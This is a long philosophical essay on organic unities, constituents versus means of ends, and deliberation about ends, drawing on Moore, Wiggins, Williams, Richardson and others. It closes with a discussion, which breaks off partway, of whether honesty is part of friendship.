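On this reply, each part of happiness combines an activity with someone's enjoyment of it. Moore sets out a theory about the value of such combinations in the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*. He holds that we must not assume that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts, and he calls a whole *organic* if its value differs from that sum.

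Moore's example is being conscious of a beautiful object. A beautiful object that nobody ever sees has little value, or perhaps none. Consciousness by itself does not seem to be worth much either, since being conscious of something dull often has hardly any value, even when there is nothing bad about the object. Yet being conscious of something beautiful has great value, more than the value of consciousness added to the value of the object.

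A whole can also be worse than the sum of its parts. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood, 2013) discusses Moore's example of malicious pleasure. If pleasure is good and suffering is bad, simple addition implies that someone's enjoyment of another person's suffering makes the situation better. Moore thought the pleasure was still good but the whole was bad. Heathwood notes that one can keep simple addition by denying that being pleased has any value apart from what the person is pleased about.

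Moore distinguishes a part of a good thing from a means to it by how each is necessary. Suppose a string quartet can play in a cold hall only if the heating is on. The heating and the cello are both necessary for the performance. But if human fingers worked well in the cold, exactly the same performance could take place without the heating, whereas no change in the laws of nature could produce it without the cello. Aristotle had warned in the *Eudemian Ethics* that people mistake the necessary conditions of happiness for its parts. Moore adds a way to tell them apart that works whether the condition comes before the good or at the same time.

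However, his test applies only to one exact whole. It shows that golf was part of Ackrill's holiday, but not that replacing golf with something else would have made the holiday worse.

Moore also says that a part cannot cause the whole it belongs to, because it would then have to cause itself. When people say that a part is a means to the whole, they often mean that it is a means to the other parts. If Ben's trust is part of his friendship with Ana, her honesty can be another part of the friendship and also a cause of his trust, but it does not cause the whole friendship.

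Moore then claims that a part of a valuable whole may have no more value in itself than a means has. Two stones are two in number, he says, but neither stone is two, and in the same way a valuable whole can have worthless parts. In his view, a part has exactly the same intrinsic value inside the whole as outside it. To call something valuable "merely as a part" is to say that it has no intrinsic value but belongs to a whole that does.

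### Worth 0 and 1 apart, and 10 together

Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, suggests that Mill's "higher pleasures" can be read as organic wholes in Moore's sense. On this view, reading poetry without pleasure is worth nothing and every pleasure is worth something, but pleasure in reading poetry is worth far more than either. Hurka points out that the pleasure must be *in* the poetry, so someone who is bored by a poem while enjoying a piece of chocolate does not have a higher pleasure.

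Suppose that reading a poem without enjoying it is worth 0, enjoying a dream of reading it is worth 1, and actually reading it and enjoying it is worth 10. How much of the 10 comes from the reading, and how much from the pleasure?

| Way of counting | Reading | Pleasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each is worth alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| What the whole loses without it | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| What each adds, starting with the reading | 0 | 10 | 10 |
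| What each adds, starting with the pleasure | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Average of the two orders | 4.5 | 5.5 | 10 |

Counting each part alone leaves 9 units out. Counting what the whole would lose without each part gives a total of 19, because most of the value depends on both parts and so is counted twice. Adding the parts one at a time gives the right total, but credits the extra value of the combination to whichever part is added second. Averaging the two orders also gives the right total, and game theorists divide the proceeds of joint ventures this way, but it assumes that the two orders should count equally. The numbers 0, 1 and 10 are not enough to decide between these methods.

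Moore would say that the reading is still worth 0 and the pleasure 1, and that the remaining 9 belongs to the whole as a whole. Hurka's 1998 paper *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* contrasts this with the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's view that parts can change in value when they enter a whole. On her view, the reading might be worth 9 and the pleasure 1, with nothing left over. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, also argues that even intrinsic value can vary with context.

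If the parts change in value, we have to say which of them changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* raises this problem for Dancy in the case of malicious pleasure, where either the pleasure might have become bad or the pain might have become worse. In the poem example, the value of the reading could have risen from 0 to 9, or that of the pleasure from 1 to 10. Moore does not have to choose. Campbell Brown's *Two kinds of holism about values* sides with Moore, partly on the grounds that letting values vary multiplies them needlessly. But Moore's method is less helpful to someone who wants to know what she would lose by giving up poetry, because it assigns most of the value to neither part.

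Brown (2020) argues in *The Significance of Value Additivity* that how we divide a whole's value among its parts matters only if some of the parts could exist on their own. Otherwise, only the total matters. Reading without pleasure and the pleasant dream can each exist, so 0 and 1 are the values of things a person could end up with. But when Clara pays for a friend's dinner without any fuss, the lack of fuss could not exist by itself. It hardly matters what value anyone gives it, because she will never have to choose it alone.

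Hurka argues that what matters about pleasure in poetry is that it *fits* its object, unlike pleasure in counting blades of grass. If fitting pleasures are already valuable for that reason, the 1 in the example may have been too low, and the value of the whole may be just the sum of the values of its parts.

### "Is it valuable in itself?"

Suppose the reader is asked whether reading poetry is valuable in itself. Moore's method is to consider how good a thing would be in isolation. If she imagines reading without any enjoyment, she should answer no. If she instead imagines the pleasure without the reading, as in the dream, she finds 9 of the 10 units gone.

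The reading is not merely a means to pleasure. If she valued it only for the pleasure it caused, the dream, which gives her that pleasure without the reading, would also be worth 10. Her bus fare to the library is merely a means, since she could save it and lose nothing if the library brought the book to her door. Yet the fare and the reading are both worth 0 in isolation, so an interviewer who kept only what people find valuable in isolation would discard both.

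Korsgaard (1983) explains how this mistake arises. People confuse the question of whether a thing's goodness depends on conditions outside it with the question of whether they value it as an end or as a means. They then think that anything whose goodness depends on its being pleasant must be a mere means to pleasure. The reading in the example is worth nothing unless the reader enjoys it, but she can still value it as an end.

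### Lewis's contributory value

In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), the American philosopher C. I. Lewis used the term *contributory* value for what an experience, or part of an experience, contributes to a whole. The encyclopedia article *Value and Valuation* lists this as one of five kinds of value that he distinguished. *Utility* is usefulness for some purpose, whether or not the purpose is good. *Instrumental* value is being good as a means to something good. A painting has *inherent* value because people have good experiences when they look at it. *Intrinsic* value is being good as an end or in itself.

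Moore would have said that something with only contributory value has no value at all. With Lewis's term, we can say that reading without enjoyment is worth nothing alone and still contributes to something worth 10. But the term does not specify how much the reading contributes, since one could call either 9 or 4.5 its contribution. Lewis also ascribes contributory value to experiences, so the term could apply at most to the miser's experience of owning his coins, not to the coins themselves.

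### Piper on constituents of happiness

Piper (2013) returns to the parts of happiness in *Rationality and the structure of the self*, where she criticizes utility theory's principle that a rational agent maximizes utility whenever she acts. The classical interpretation defines utility as a conscious state such as happiness, pleasure or the satisfaction of desire. Piper allows that some of a person's ends might constitute this state, but argues that the theory still treats them as instruments.

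She separates how an end is related to happiness from how the agent thinks about that relation. Ends are *structurally constitutive* of happiness if they always occur together and jointly make it up, and *structurally instrumental* if happiness is a distinct consequence of them. An end is *intentionally constitutive* of happiness if wanting it is wanting happiness, and *intentionally instrumental* if the agent wants it only because she believes that happiness will result.

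Piper thinks that deep friendships may be structurally constitutive of happiness, while a well-paid job may not be. But someone who makes friends only because friendship makes her happy treats her friends as instruments, even if the friendships are part of her happiness. According to Piper, classical utility theory treats all of a person's ends as instruments in this way. As a counterexample, she describes Ruby, who holds back partly because she wants to behave with dignity and partly because it is the most natural and comfortable way for her to act. Ruby values her actions as actions, apart from what she means to achieve by them.

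Piper's example of friendship is weaker than the distinction it illustrates. She counts friendship as part of a mental state because the state always accompanies it. But an effect can always accompany its cause without the cause being part of it, and Moore could object that a friendship is no more part of someone's feelings than a coin is. Piper's main argument survives this objection because it concerns what the agent intends, and an end outside the agent's happiness can certainly be an instrument to it.

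Piper's terms also reveal a tension in Mill's argument. Mill says that the miser's desire for money is "not a different thing from the desire of happiness", which makes money intentionally constitutive of happiness. Yet he also says that people who love virtue for itself desire it *because* being conscious of it is a pleasure, which sounds intentionally instrumental. He can hold both views if the pleasure is what loving virtue consists in, rather than a result the person is seeking. He therefore needs his claim that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are the same fact. Without it, he would have to give up either the claim that people desire virtue for itself or the claim that they desire only happiness.

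## Wiggins: deliberating about what would count as the end

Mill's miser comes to love money by association, not by concluding that it belongs in a happy life. This fits a common view of practical reason, on which desire supplies a person's ends and reason only finds the means to them. *Instrumentalism* (Fehige 2001) defines instrumentalism as the claim that people can choose means more or less rationally, but that the ends themselves can't be assessed in this way.

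According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, Candace Vogler regards instrumentalism as the default view in contemporary philosophy. Millgram (1991), in *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, attacks it but explains its appeal. If someone asks why she should do something, it is hard to see what reason there could be except that it gets her something she wants. Her reasoning then has to start from her wants, so it seems she can't use it to work out what to want in the first place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* gives another reason for the view's appeal. Criticising ends rationally seems to require objective values to judge them by, and many philosophers doubt that such values fit a scientific picture of the world.

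An instrumentalist can still criticize one end by appeal to others. If a woman's love of leisure will keep her from a professional success she cares about more, she has reason to put leisure second. But she already had both ends and cared more about success, so she only worked out what followed.

### Kolnai on choosing a means

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means, not ends. Kolnai (1962) took the opposite view in *Deliberation is of Ends*. Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, credits Kolnai with the point that discovering a causal means to an end is not in itself practical reasoning.

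Suppose a traveller works out from the timetable that the 9.15 train will get her to Edinburgh by two. A railway clerk who never leaves London can work out the same thing in the same way, and neither of them has yet reasoned about what to do. The traveller begins to do so when she asks whether to *take* the 9.15. It then matters that the train costs forty pounds more than the coach, and that her mother could meet the train but not the coach, because she cares about the money and about seeing her mother apart from getting to Edinburgh. Similarly, in Williams's own example of practical reasoning, a person concludes that she should do something because it would be the most convenient, economical or pleasant way to satisfy a desire, and which way that is depends partly on her other desires.

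So even a choice between two means to a fixed end involves comparing ends. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* cites both men for the stronger view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. It contrasts them with the many philosophers who reject instrumentalism but still treat instrumental reasoning as a central case.

An instrumentalist could accept everything in the example of the traveller. She wants to reach Edinburgh, save money and see her mother, and she has to find the option that best serves these three ends together. Nothing in the example shows that deliberating changes any of them, or that she was unclear about what they were.

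### What a choice reveals

In *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (first published 1975–76), Wiggins describes people who do not yet know what their end amounts to. He distinguishes instruments to an end from constituents of it, and argues that Aristotle's account of choice has to cover both.

Wiggins's evidence is Aristotle's remark that choice is closely bound up with virtue and tells characters apart better than actions do. Suppose two brothers each inherit a house and want to live well. One sells his house and spends the money at the races. The other keeps his and lets the spare rooms cheaply to students. If choosing meant only picking efficient instruments, the first brother's choices would show only whether he sold the house efficiently, which a bad man can do as easily as a good one. His choices show his character because they show what he thinks living well is. In Wiggins's words,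 the choices of a bad or self-indulgent man reveal his "misconceptions of the end". His actions would reveal less, since a weak-willed man might lose his money at the races in the same way while believing that this was no way to live.

Wiggins calls this the only straightforward way to make sense of Aristotle's remark, but Kolnai's point suggests another. A clerk who gets a promotion by slandering his rival, when he could have worked harder, has chosen only a means, but the choice tells us a good deal about him because it shows how little he cares about his rival or the truth. Choosing instruments can therefore reveal character when other ends are at stake. Wiggins needs a further argument that people also deliberate about what an end consists of, and he finds it in ordinary decisions.

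### A search for what would qualify

Wiggins observes that people often begin with a very vague description of what they want, such as a satisfying career or an amusing evening. Before they can ask what would cause it, they have to find something definite that would count as it and that they could do. Then they can look for means, and if the means prove too difficult, they may have to look for a better specification.

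Suppose Nora, a nurse, has a week off in June and nine hundred pounds to spend, and she wants a good holiday. She can already do a few things, such as renewing her passport or saving more money, because they would help with almost any holiday. To that extent, means can come before a specification of the end. But she can't book anything until she chooses a destination.

Nora begins by assuming that she needs rest, and considers a week on a beach in Crete. When she imagines the third day in detail, she is bored. Next she thinks of walking a stretch of the Northumberland coast. While she is looking at maps, her sister messages her to complain that she has the same week off and nothing to do. Nora realizes that they have not had a long conversation for a year, and that she misses this more than sleep. A week of walking and talking with her sister would be a good holiday.

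Now she can look for means. She checks trains and guesthouses, and finds the guesthouses are twelve miles apart, which is too far for her sister's bad knee. She could look for a taxi for the difficult parts, but this makes her reconsider what she wanted from the walk. She wanted the company and the sea, and hardly cared about covering the distance. So she decides on a cottage near the beach, with short walks, and starts looking for means again.

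The train to Northumberland is only an instrumental means to Nora's holiday, whereas her good holiday will consist of the week at the cottage.

### Where the calculation stops

Someone might reply that Nora could have saved herself trouble by estimating the effects of each plan. In *Rationality within Reason* (1992), Schmidtz imagines having to decide whether to go and fight for a cause he believes in or stay with a family who need him. His friends tell him to list the possible outcomes, assign each a probability and a numerical utility, multiply, and choose the option with the highest total. He answers that he can only guess at the outcomes, and knows neither their probabilities nor how to gauge their utilities.

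Much of Schmidtz's difficulty comes from not knowing what will happen, but Nora's would remain even if she knew. Suppose she has a perfect forecast of both weeks, which will cost the same. At the cottage she will have twenty hours of conversation with her sister and three dry days. In Crete she will have four hours, by telephone, and seven dry days. Let *h* be what an hour of conversation adds to a holiday and *d* what a dry day adds, and assume for simplicity that these amounts add up. Then the cottage is worth 20*h* + 3*d* and Crete is worth 4*h* + 7*d*, so the cottage is better if 16*h* is greater than 4*d*. This means the cottage is better if a dry day adds less to the holiday than four hours of conversation do.

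That is useful because it turns a large question into a smaller one that she may find easier to answer. But the forecast doesn't give values for *h* or *d*, or show that conversation and weather are the right things to count. It also includes her hours of sleep, the number of gulls she will see and the length of the queue at the airport. Calculating effects can't help her choose from this list or assign values to what she chooses, because she already knows every effect and still has to decide which of them would make the week a good holiday.

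She could decide to count only pleasure and, if she had a forecast of pleasant hours, add them up. But she would then have specified a good holiday as a pleasant one, and she might have reason not to. People sometimes spend a week visiting the village their grandparents came from, find much of it sad, and consider it the best holiday they have had.

Nora also doesn't have to find values for *h* and *d*. In a companion paper, *Weakness of Will, Commensurability, and the Objects of Deliberation and Desire*, Wiggins (1980) points out that Aristotle calls the idea of a universal common measure absurd and denies that knowledge and money share one. Aristotle only needs to assume that a person who has to act can ask which course is better from the point of view of living well. Nora can likewise judge, without measuring the value of sunshine in hours of talk, that the cottage would make a better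 holiday.

Wiggins reads Aristotle's claim that happiness lacks nothing in a similarly modest way. Happiness must contain everything that a person who had chosen such a life would think worth bothering with, but it need not contain everything that anybody would find valuable. Ackrill, however, takes happiness to include every final end. If Wiggins is right, the absence of Cretan sunshine need not be a defect in Nora's week, since someone who has chosen that sort of holiday may not think it worth bothering with.

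### Noticing

Nora's decision depended on a message in which her sister did not mention Nora's holiday. Nora had cared about her sister all along, but she had not connected this with her week off until the message arrived. Wiggins treats this kind of noticing as central to deliberation. People have to notice for themselves which of their concerns a situation affects, and a person of practical wisdom is good at this.

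He explains it through Aristotle's *practical syllogism*, a pattern of reasoning that ends in an action. One premise concerns something good, and the other something possible. In Nora's case, the first might be that time with her sister is worth having, and the second that her sister is free in June. Wiggins says that agents can see in the truth of the second premise "a way of ministering to some concern" that the first expresses, and that seeing this explains what they do.

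The written syllogism makes this look easier than it is, because it puts the two premises side by side. Nora's brother, who is just as fond of their sister, could read the same message and see only a complaint. He would have both premises available but draw no conclusion. A rule such as "Consider your family when planning holidays" would have helped him here, but not with her knee, the price of the cottage or whatever comes up next. He would need a rule for each concern and a way of telling when each rule applied, which is the ability the rules were supposed to replace.

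Nora started out thinking of a good holiday as a rest, and the message led her to think of it as time with someone. For an instrumentalist, noticing that her sister is free gives Nora a new belief, which she combines with a desire she already had. This is accurate, but it leaves out the change in the end she was trying to specify.

### Williams: specification within a person's existing motives

Bernard Williams accepted that people reason in this way and thought it compatible with a view descended from Hume's. He held that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation connects doing it with her *subjective motivational set*, which is everything that already moves her. On the simplest version of this view, which he called "sub-Humean", an action must either cause one of her desires to be satisfied or directly satisfy it. He thought this version was too simple in several ways.

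False beliefs can mislead a person about her reasons. In Bernard Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. He thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. His belief would explain his drinking it, but he has no reason to do so. Besides desires in the ordinary sense, a person's motivational set can include loyalties, patterns of emotional reaction, projects, and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways.

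Williams also recognizes kinds of deliberation other than finding causes. People work out how to fit several desires together, for instance by satisfying one before another. They consider which of two conflicting desires they attach more weight to. Like Wiggins, Williams thinks they can do this without assuming that both provide amounts of a single commodity. They also look for what he calls "constitutive solutions", as when someone who wants entertainment decides what would make for an entertaining evening. While deliberating, they may imagine a prospect more concretely and lose the desire for it, as Nora did with Crete, or acquire a new desire.

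This concedes a great deal to Wiggins, but Williams still holds that all such reasoning has to start from something that already moves the person. His example is Owen Wingrave, the hero of a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because the men of the family have always been soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and deliberating from his motivational set would not lead him to enlist. If his family are right, he must be able to reach the motive to enlist by reasoning correctly, whatever motives he starts with. Williams replies that Owen would have nothing to reason from, and finds it very plausible that all claims like the family's are false.

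If Owen instead does want to do something his family can be proud of, his end is vague, and he can deliberate about what would count. Joining the army would be one specification, and becoming a doctor might be another. If his grandfather says that only the army would really count, they disagree about what it is to be a credit to the family, and telling Owen more about how to enlist would not help.

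Constitutive reasoning therefore counts against the view that reason can only find causes of what a person already definitely wants. It doesn't refute the broader view that all reasoning about action depends on existing motives. An instrumentalist may try to keep the name by broadening what it covers. Vogler, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, describes "calculative" reasons that cover the parts of a larger whole as well as the steps toward an end. If the cottage counts as a means in this sense, Nora was looking for means all along, but "means" no longer implies that she knew her end before she started looking.

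### Richardson: specifying for the best fit

If reason can specify a vague end, it must be possible to specify it well or badly. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), Henry Richardson asks how a person can avoid specifying her ends arbitrarily. He answers that she should specify an end so that it fits best with all her other ends. He draws on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom and includes trained perception in the method, because perceiving her situation helps a person recognize which ends are involved.

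Suppose Nora also feels that she should see more of her father, who lives alone. If she treats this and her holiday as two fixed demands on one week, she has to divide the days between them or put one demand first. With Richardson's method, she can instead look for a cottage twenty minutes from her father's house, so that he can join them for supper. This lets her achieve both ends without ranking them, because she has decided what each will amount to that week.

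Richardson allows the *content* of the ends to change, whereas the instrumentalist criticizes one end by another, as with leisure and professional success, where one gives way because the other matters more. He also extends the method to what he calls ultimate ends, which a person values solely for their own sake, and argues that it works with either an Aristotelian or a Kantian account of what those ends are.

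"Best fit" seems to be a real standard, since a plan can fail it. If Nora had booked Crete and then remembered her father, she would have had a reason to reconsider that did not depend on the price of flights. The standard's weakness is that a person can make her ends fit together by giving up the awkward ones. Nora's plans would fit very well if she stopped caring about her father. Richardson can say that the fit must be among *all* her ends, and that someone who merely overlooks her father has not perceived her situation properly. This reply works if she has forgotten him, but if she has stopped caring, no comparison among her remaining ends will show that anything is missing. A miser who wanted only to have money and keep it safe would also meet the standard very well.

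### Reasoning or invention?

Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, gives an example of a goal too vague to act on. During the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and their main contractor, Matra Transport, spent about half a billion francs on a guided transport system called Aramis. Passengers would sit down, enter a destination and ride there without changes or stops. Commuters might well have said that somebody should build it, but no supplier can bid for a part until someone has decided what the vehicle is, and design consists largely in deciding this.

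Critics of specification, including Millgram, have asked what makes one specification correct. Suppose one team of engineers designs small cars on rails and another designs driverless taxis, and both designs would take passengers from point to point without stopping. If nothing makes one of them the right version of Aramis, then a team that settles on rails has made up a goal, not found out what the goal was. The same would apply to Nora and her cottage. The critics object that reasoning requires a difference between right and wrong answers, and a person who simply invents an answer cannot get it wrong.

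Some specifications are easily shown to be wrong. A train that stopped at every station would not be Aramis, however well it ran, and a week of extra shifts at the hospital would not be a holiday. Understanding the words is enough to rule out these cases, but it leaves many candidates.

Richardson's requirement of fit rules out more of them. It would count against the cars on rails if the city also wanted to avoid digging up its streets. Two designs might still fit equally well. The engineers can then only pick one, and the objection is right that picking is not reasoning, but the work that narrowed the choice can still have been reasoning. A poet who tries eight endings for a line and has good grounds for rejecting seven has reasoned about the poem, even though no ending was established as right in advance and a ninth might have done just as well.

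Wiggins can make a bolder reply. He stresses Aristotle's view that we wish for the good because we think it good, not the other way round. On this view, finding and specifying the end is an intellectual problem. Nora's decision about the cottage expresses a belief that such a week would be worth having, and this belief could be false even if the cottage fits everything else she wants. This reply allows for right and wrong answers, as the objection requires, but it assumes that some ways of living really are better than others, which instrumentalists are unlikely to grant.

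Millgram prefers an account on which people correct their ends through experience. In his 1991 dissertation, he argues that attending to pleasure can show a person which things are desirable in themselves. He also argues that people have to revise their desires when they learn what two things they desire really are and find that they cannot have both, and that love and friendship have a role in the rational adjustment of ends. He later called the kind of inference he defends *practical induction*, and Buckareff describes it in a review as an alternative to instrumentalism. If Nora has spent three summers on beaches and was restless by the middle of each week, she can infer that beach holidays are not good ones for her, much as she might infer from three wet Junes that June is wet.

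Practical induction works better for holidays than for careers, because people take many holidays. Someone who has never worked has no experience to generalize from, and by the time she has some, the work may have changed her. Suppose Nora hesitated between nursing and law, chose nursing, and is now glad. She may be glad because nursing was right for her. But years on a ward have also taught her to care about what nurses care about. If years in a law office would have made her equally glad to be a lawyer, her satisfaction is weak evidence that she chose correctly. The worry about invention is most serious in cases like this, because someone whose values have been changed by acting on a specification is unlikely to find it mistaken.

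### Fehige's reply for the instrumentalist

Fehige says that whether it seems wrong to exempt ends from rational criticism depends on how rich a notion of an end one starts with. If "ends" include every passing urge, the instrumentalist will look foolish for accepting them all. Fehige therefore proposes a more demanding notion, on which our ends are the things dear to our hearts. To act rationally is in essence to look after those things as well as we can. Something is dear to a person if fully representing it to herself would please her.

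Fehige gives the example of a father, a plumber, who is repairing a dripping tap. He is not thinking of his children, but they are still dear to him, because he *would* be pleased if he thought fully about their being happy. A person may also be drugged, half asleep, or too miserable for even good news to cheer her up. Fehige therefore thinks it is better to ask how she would feel in a cool hour, and whether the thought of having something would please her more than the thought of not having it.

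He cites Mill as an earlier supporter of the link between desire and pleasant thoughts. But a pleasant thought need not be a thought about pleasure. The father cares about his children's future happiness, not about the pleasure he takes in thinking they will be happy.

On this account, much of Nora's deliberation could have been finding out what she already cared about. When she imagined the third day in Crete and felt bored, she was picturing the trip more fully than before, and her boredom showed that she had not really wanted it. When she thought of a week with her sister, she was pleased. She corrected her beliefs about her desires, so an instrumentalist need not say that she reasoned her way to a new end. This also answers the charge of invention, because there is a fact about how she would feel that she can get wrong.

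The reply works less well for the vague end itself. Fehige requires the person to imagine the prospect vividly, but nobody can vividly imagine a good holiday without imagining it somewhere in particular. Nora has to think of a definite holiday before the test applies. She can then learn from her feelings whether she likes it, but they could not have led her to think of the cottage while she was considering only beaches. Fehige can treat thinking of candidates as a matter of imagination and judging them as a matter of feeling, but Wiggins would say that most of the difficulty lay in thinking of the right one.

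Christine Korsgaard has a more general objection to instrumentalism. As *Practical Nihilism* presents it, she argues that the considerations that lead people to reject all rational standards for ends also threaten the requirement to take the means to them, since that requirement is itself a standard. So one must either accept standards for ends too or give up practical reason altogether. Korsgaard rules out the second option, but *Practical Nihilism* defends it as a live one and concludes that her argument is incomplete. Even if it were complete, her argument would not show that Nora's way of specifying a holiday is the kind of reasoning that instrumentalism leaves out.

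One complication that Fehige lists bears on constitutive means. Mary is thrilled by some news only because it will serve as a means to things dear to her. Fehige hesitates to say that the news itself is dear to her, and suggests refining the definition to deal with such cases. Suppose Nora is pleased to hear that there are seats left on the train and that the cottage is free, in both cases because of her holiday. A refinement that excluded everything she welcomes for the sake of something else would exclude the cottage as well as the train, although the week at the cottage is the holiday she wants. To exclude only the train, Fehige would have to distinguish what makes up an end from what causes it, and he cannot do that from the pleasure Nora takes in the thought of each.

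## Honesty and friendship: what it takes to be a part

Nora's train was clearly a means to her holiday and not part of it, even though she was as pleased about the seats as about the cottage. It is harder to say whether honesty is part of a friendship or only good for it. The story of Ana and Ben relied on the assumption that it is a part, and Edelman assumes the same when he uses this example to explain his interviews about values. But people who call honesty part of friendship can mean more than one thing.

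### Three claims about honesty

The *necessity claim* is that no friendship can exist without honesty. The weaker *defect claim* is that people who deceive each other may be friends, but their friendship is worse as a friendship. The *strengthening claim* is that honesty tends to make friendships closer or longer-lasting.

The strengthening claim is about causes, and a researcher could test it by following a few thousand friendships for ten years. One pair of devoted friends who lied to each other every day would only be an exception to it. The same pair would refute the necessity claim but not the defect claim, which allows that they are friends. Anyone who defends the defect claim needs a standard for judging friendships, much as calling a blunt knife a bad knife relies on the idea that knives are for cutting. The standard also has to exclude faults unrelated to friendship. If Ana lived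 in Aberdeen and Ben in Penzance, they would spend a lot on train fares, but that would not make them worse friends.

A defender of the necessity claim has to show that friendship requires honesty because of what friendship consists in. Necessity alone does not make honesty a part of friendship, since friendship also requires breathing, which is not a part of it.

### Why friendship is not the product of friendly acts

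If friendly acts produced friendship the way watering produces a green lawn, honesty could only be a cause of friendship, not a part of it. In Book VIII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes people who love a friend because he is useful or pleasant from people who love him for himself. He says the first kind of friendship breaks up easily once the friend stops being useful or pleasant. Kapur (1991), in *Consequentialism and Friendship*, draws a similar line between "means friendships" and "end friendships". Suppose a colleague plays squash with Ben because Ben hands out contracts. When Ben resigns, the colleague finds another partner who hands out contracts and has lost nothing. Ben's friend Ana could not replace him in this way, because she wants things to go well for *him*.

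Ana does not value Ben as an instrument, but her visits and advice might still be instruments for producing a friendship that she values for itself. Stocker (1981), in *Values and purposes*, opposes this view by distinguishing acting *out of* friendship from acting *for the sake of* friendship. Suppose Ben breaks his leg and Ana brings him soup. If she explains that she is doing it to maintain their friendship, he may well be disappointed. He would expect a friend to bring soup because he is hungry and can't stand at the stove. If friendly acts were instruments for producing friendship, aiming at friendship should be the best way to be a friend, but it seems to be a rather poor one.

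Friends can still think about their friendship. Ana may ring Ben because they have not spoken since March and she is afraid of losing touch, and this makes her no less his friend. But Stocker's distinction makes it harder to describe Ana as honest "for the sake of the friendship". If she tells Ben the truth because he is about to make a big decision and needs to hear it, she is thinking about Ben rather than the friendship. Her honesty can still be part of the friendship, just as a cellist's notes are part of a quartet even when she is thinking only about the notes.

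### What a cheat cannot win

Stocker's argument supports the view that friendship has parts, but it does not show that honesty is one of them. Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) offers a way to argue that it is. MacIntyre imagines offering sweets to an intelligent seven-year-old who badly wants them but has no wish to play chess. The child gets fifty cents' worth a week for playing, and the same again for winning. As long as he cares only about the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes that the child will in time find other reasons to play, such as the analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity that chess calls for. He calls these goods *internal* to the practice of chess, because people can get them only by playing chess or something like it. Sweets are an external good, because the child could get them in other ways.

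A child who moves his opponent's rook while she is out of the room may get the sweets offered for winning, but he has not beaten her, because playing by the rules is part of beating her at chess.

Ana could likewise get a lot from Ben by lying to him, including his company, his help when she moves house, and even his trust. But she could not get him to like her as she is. If Ben is fond of her partly because he thinks she has never owed anybody money, he is fond of someone slightly different. Ben loses something too, because he believes he is hearing what his friend thinks when he is hearing what she has decided to tell him. The best argument for the defect claim is that if part of what friends have together is knowing and liking each other as they are, Ana's lies make the friendship worse even if Ben never finds out.

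The comparison with chess is limited because the rules of chess determine what counts as cheating, whereas friendship has no rule book and friends disagree about how frank to be. MacIntyre gives an example closer to friendship. One of a group of friends dies in obscure circumstances. Another discovers how it happened, tells one surviving friend the truth and lies to a different one, who later finds out. MacIntyre says that the discoverer cannot then claim to have the same relationship of friendship with both, even if he lied to spare the friend pain. The example shows that lying can change the friendship itself, not only its consequences. The change need not be for the worse, but the friend who heard the lie would have some reason to feel that he was considered less of a friend.

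### Pretended friends

Aristotle comes closest to the necessity claim in Book IX. If a man pretends to love someone for his character but really loves him for his usefulness, Aristotle says, the victim has more right to complain than the victim of a counterfeiter, because friendship is worth more than money. Perhaps a dishonest friend is not a friend at all, just as a forged coin is not real money.

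This reasoning supports less than it seems to, because the pretender also lacks goodwill. If he admitted that, he would be honest and still not a friend. To test whether friendship needs honesty, we have to imagine someone who cares but lies. Suppose an undercover police officer spends two years in a protest group and grows fond of one of its members, Priya. He has given her a false name, a false job and a false childhood, but he sits with her every evening when she is in hospital, though no one has ordered him to. When Priya learns who he is, she says she never knew him, and he says he really was her friend.

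Kapur defines friendship as mutual and roughly equal goodwill, liking and pleasure, and by that definition the officer is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship* (2005) defines it as each friend's concern for the other's welfare, for the other's sake, together with some degree of intimacy. Neither definition mentions honesty, but Priya can appeal to the requirement of intimacy, because it is doubtful how intimate she could have been with a man whose name she did not know. The claim that honesty is necessary for friendship is therefore plausible only in a modest form, which requires friends to be honest enough to know each other to some extent but still allows many lies.

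### Refusing to trade

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz defines a *constituent good* as an element of something good in itself that contributes to its value, so that the whole would be worth less without it. This is close to what Lewis called contributory value. Raz also argues that to be capable of friendship, a person must regard friendship and money as not open to comparison, and refuse to exchange one for the other. Someone who would give up a friend for the right sum has misunderstood what a friend is. This attitude differs from believing that friendship is worth more than money, since a person could believe that and still name a very high price.

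This refusal does not cover every choice in which money and friendship conflict. People take better-paid jobs in distant cities and see less of their friends, and no one thinks they have sold them. But if a stranger offers Ana ten thousand pounds never to speak to Ben again, and she asks for twenty thousand, something was already wrong with the friendship, and would have been even if the stranger had never come. The refusal to trade is therefore a standing fact about how a friend would choose. It is not a cause that acts on the friendship from outside, and usually it is not even an event.

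In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, Cocking and Oakley (1995) generalize the point by arguing that relationships differ in their "governing conditions" as well as in the motives people act on within them. A man might bring his friend soup out of pure affection and yet be ready to end the friendship as soon as he could do more good elsewhere. His motive would be what Stocker wanted, but Cocking and Oakley think the condition on which he keeps up the relationship would still conflict with friendship.

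This suggests that, for honesty, what Ana would lie to Ben for matters more than whether she ever lies to him. If she would accept five hundred pounds to mislead him about his plan, or mislead him to avoid a dull conversation, she is willing to trade honesty for her own benefit. We would judge her quite differently if she would lie only to spare him terror in the last hour of his life.

### Kind lies and loyal lies

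Suppose Ben is dying and asks Ana whether the novel he wrote was any good. She thinks it was dreadful but says she loved it. Most people would still consider them friends, so friendship does not require complete honesty. People may even think better of her for lying. In *Are liars ethical*, Levine and Schweitzer (2014) found across three studies that people judged some well-meant lies more ethical than honest statements.

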